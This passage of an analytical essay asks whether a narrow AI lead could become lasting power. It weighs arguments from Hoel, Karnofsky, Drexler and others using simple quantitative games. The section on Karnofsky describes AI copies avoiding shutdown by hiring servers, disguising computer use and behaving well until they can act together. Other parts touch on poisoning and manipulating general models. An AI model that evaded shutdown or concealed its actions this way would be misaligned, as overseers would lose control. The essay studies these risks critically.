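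They also argue that people could extract useful parts from a more advanced system and check work they could never have done themselves. Undergraduates, for example, learn quantum mechanics in a few years, although it took thousands of years and several scientific revolutions to discover. This is a strong argument that the weaker side can catch up if it can see what the leader has found, but a much weaker one if the leader keeps its discoveries secret.

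Hoel goes further and argues that superior intelligence often loses to superior resources. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he says he could easily beat a superintelligent chess player that had only a king and pawns. He also expects great players of the video game StarCraft to consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late. A single AI system trying to conquer the world would be in a far worse position, like a player who starts with one unit on a map covered with enemy bases.

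The chess example is sound, but Leela's success without a rook shows that great skill can overcome a large handicap. The larger problem is that Hoel treats humanity as one player. A commenter on his essay replied that humanity responds to new threats much less intelligently than an individual does. Another expected people to hand over control voluntarily, because an AI's decisions would seem better than their own. The owner of a leading system would also start with data centres, customers and probably a friendly government.

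A simple game can make the contest between quantity and quality more precise. Alice has N simple AI systems, and in each round every one of them has a chance p of stealing a coin from Bob. Bob has one advanced system, with a chance q of stealing C coins from Alice. Alice takes N × p coins a round on average and Bob takes C × q, so Alice comes out ahead if

N > C × q / p

If p is 5%, q is 50% and C is 100, Alice needs more than 1,000 systems. With exactly 1,000, both players take an average of 50 coins a round, but Alice nearly always takes between 36 and 64, while Bob takes either 100 or nothing. Bob has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all of the first three rounds. He would then gain about 150 coins more than Alice, which might leave her unable to pay for her systems. Alice can't count on such a streak, but she can wear Bob down by attacking in more places than he can defend.

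The result depends heavily on what the game leaves out, including the cost of running the systems. If Bob's system costs as much to run as 300 of Alice's, then with equal spending she earns 15 coins a round and he earns 50. If it costs as much as 5,000 of hers, she earns 250.

The game also fixes each system's chance of success, although a better system could improve its owner's defences. If Bob's system repairs the weaknesses that simple systems can find, and p falls to 0.05%, Alice needs 100,000 systems to break even, and if p falls to zero, no number of systems would be enough.

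Alice's steady income depends on her systems succeeding independently. If they are copies of one model and all succeed or fail together, she takes 1,000 coins in one round out of twenty and nothing in the others. Her average income is unchanged, but she can no longer wear Bob down.

A fuller version of the game lets allies add up their Elo ratings, but the result depends on where the scale starts. Two allies rated 1500 would count as 3000, and the formula would give them 76% of the points against a champion rated 2800. If we subtract 1000 from everyone's rating, the allies count as 1000 and the champion as 1800, and the formula gives the allies 1%.

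Finally, there are only two players, and both can see every move. Secrecy would probably help the advanced system more, since it could set traps, although the simple ones could act as scouts. A third player might join the weaker side, or might wait and let others take the losses from resisting. Under Lanchester's square law, opponents who join forces too late can lose to a leader they would have beaten by uniting sooner.

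### From one kind of power to another

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that advanced AI could bring new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. Either could give whoever holds a technical lead power over people who never took part in the original contest.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs is one fairly close historical comparison. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not turn that lead into lasting control. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes a US plan for international control that would have secured American dominance for a generation. The plan collapsed when Stalin realised that America's allies could easily outvote his own.

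Bostrom replies that an AI system might lack human restraint. Few people would stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, but an agent that values each extra unit of resources as much as the last would accept any such bet at better than even odds, even if the bet were a war for control of the world. That is a good reason not to rely on restraint, but it doesn't show that force would have worked in the 1940s. America had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army.

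Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much in turning a narrow lead into lasting power, because that takes years and depends on how a great many people behave. They argue that such long-term outcomes are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. For example, if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Because long-range prediction is limited in this way, they expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

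Barak and Edelman support this with cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

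This is weak evidence about AI. In the same data, executives of larger companies had higher scores, starting at 0.4 standard deviations above average for companies with 10 to 24 employees. All of these men also fell within a fairly narrow range of human ability, so the figures can't show what a much larger difference would do. One commenter added that scientists pursue long-term goals too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

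A more serious problem is that chaos is a good objection to elaborate long-term schemes but a poor one to steady accumulation, which may not require a leader to predict the distant future. One of Hoel's commenters made a similar point, that nobody needs to predict the weather if their plan will work in any weather. A fast trading firm can profit from thousands of short races without knowing next year's prices. The owner of a better AI system could similarly collect many small gains and change plans whenever something unexpected happened.

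AI systems have also become much better at long tasks since 2022. If the best agents can now do about a week of a person's work and METR's trend continues, they will be able to do a year's work about 20 months from now. But METR's tasks have answers that can be checked, unlike most decisions a chief executive makes.

A narrow lead may also be slow to become power because other people's institutions take time to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by human and organisational change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously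 rejected the papers.

Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, set out a longer version of this view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, a leading developer that wants to grow powerful by selling its system has to wait for customers and regulators, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

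But an attacker doesn't have to wait for a regulator, and slow institutions delay the defence too. During Project Glasswing, developers repaired flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reported them. Not everyone is cautious about adopting AI, either. After an update in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", yet many people resumed using it after a short interruption.

As well as relying on delay, Kapoor and colleagues call for resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want society to prepare for a world in which highly capable models are widely available. Wide availability would reduce the danger from any single leader but give more people the means to attack.

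As an example of how a lead could quickly become power, Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that if a machine could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". AlphaFold became very good at this in 2020, but nobody has yet built the molecular factories he had in mind. This suggests that winning at one narrow task may not be enough to gain power over everyone else, even when the task is scientifically important. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was imagining a superintelligent system that would also do the rest of the work.

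### Prevailing by numbers alone

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being better than people at anything. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can use the same computers to run many copies:

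copies running for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to arrive at several hundred million copies. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. If they worked together against humanity, they could outnumber their opponents, so they would not need a multiplier.

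The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose that training takes 10^26 operations, that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and that a copy writes 50 tokens a second without stopping. The computers used for training could then run at most about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. But each copy would write much faster than a person and never sleep, so it might do the work of many people.

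People could switch the computers off, though Karnofsky thinks the copies might prevent this by persuading or paying people to rent servers for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. The copies might behave well until they could all act together, as people do before a revolution. He admits these details are speculative. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI takeover also leaves open whether one would succeed.

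Another reply is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, and these will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this won't help if the systems side with one another against people. That is a large assumption, since systems from rival developers might have different goals or obey their owners. If they do obey, the balance of power still matters, and the most dangerous owner might be the one with the most computers, even if somebody else has a slightly better model.

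Karnofsky's argument therefore makes the fear of AI depend less on how well AI systems think. But it doesn't show that a narrow lead is decisive, because it requires systems with most human skills, and in it a large group of agents has the advantage over a better individual.

### Whether specialisation protects anyone

A trade-off between excellence and breadth would limit what a leading system could do by itself. A program that only plays chess can't hire lawyers or break into a bank. But its owner can change tasks, buy another specialised system, or connect one to a general model, as Queen's developers did in chess.

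How much the trade-off between excellence and breadth protects everyone else depends on how many skills the owner needs. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an ordinary general model succeeds at each one half the time, so it completes the whole attack about 6% of the time. Adding a specialist that succeeds at one stage 99% of the time only doubles that, to about 12%. With four such specialists, one for each stage, the attack succeeds about 96% of the time. The trade-off therefore offers some protection against the owner of a single narrow system, but almost none against someone who can afford a full set.

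The engineer Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers could build many specialised services, including services that develop new ones, instead of a single superintelligent agent. Together these services could do all the same work. Each would have a limited task, and none would need its own plans for the world. Hoel similarly predicts a "tangled bank" of machine intelligences, each adapted to its own niche.

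The usual objection to Drexler's proposal is that customers want whole projects finished, so developers will connect the separate services and put an agent in charge. Coding agents already work this way when they call other programs. The proposal could still make AI safer, because people can inspect and limit separate services more easily than one agent that does everything. But a company that owns all the services would have the abilities of a general system.

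El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, recommend specialisation as a safety measure. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks, however complicated it is inside. By this definition, a huge model that only recommends videos is specialised.

Part of their argument concerns attacks on AI models themselves. General models learn from huge, varied collections of text, where harmful examples planted by an attacker are hard to spot. They also have more parameters, which makes private data harder to protect, and they accept longer inputs, which gives attackers more room to manipulate them. These are good reasons to expect a general system to have more weaknesses, although a large developer can also spend more on protecting it.

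Another part comes from ordinary software engineering. A module with a single job needs very few privileges. An image classifier, for example, doesn't need access to the internet or to anyone's files. Experts can also study a single-purpose module thoroughly. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, does only one thing, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit this for the decades of close study that have made it a trusted part of nearly all modern software.

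Suppose a general assistant controls a company's email, bank account and customer records, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over. The company then has a 1% chance of losing all three. If three separate systems each control one of them, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking over each system, the expected number of losses is the same, but the chance of losing all three falls to one in a million. If the three systems are copies of the same underlying model, an attacker may be able to use one weakness to take over all of them, which would remove much of this protection.

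El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare such arrangements to the separation of powers in a constitution and contrast them with company towns, where one employer also owned most of the houses and shops. The analogy works best when different people own the parts. A company that splits its assistant into three systems is safer from intruders but keeps all its own power.

They acknowledge that specialised systems can be dangerous too. An algorithm that only recommends content can spread hatred to a very large audience. Many useful tasks, such as translation, are also hard to specify precisely enough to prove that a system does them correctly. And an organisation or country that wants to depend on nobody else may prefer generality, even when everyone else would be safer if it specialised. Those who most want power are therefore the least likely to specialise voluntarily, so specialisation would need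 enforceable rules.
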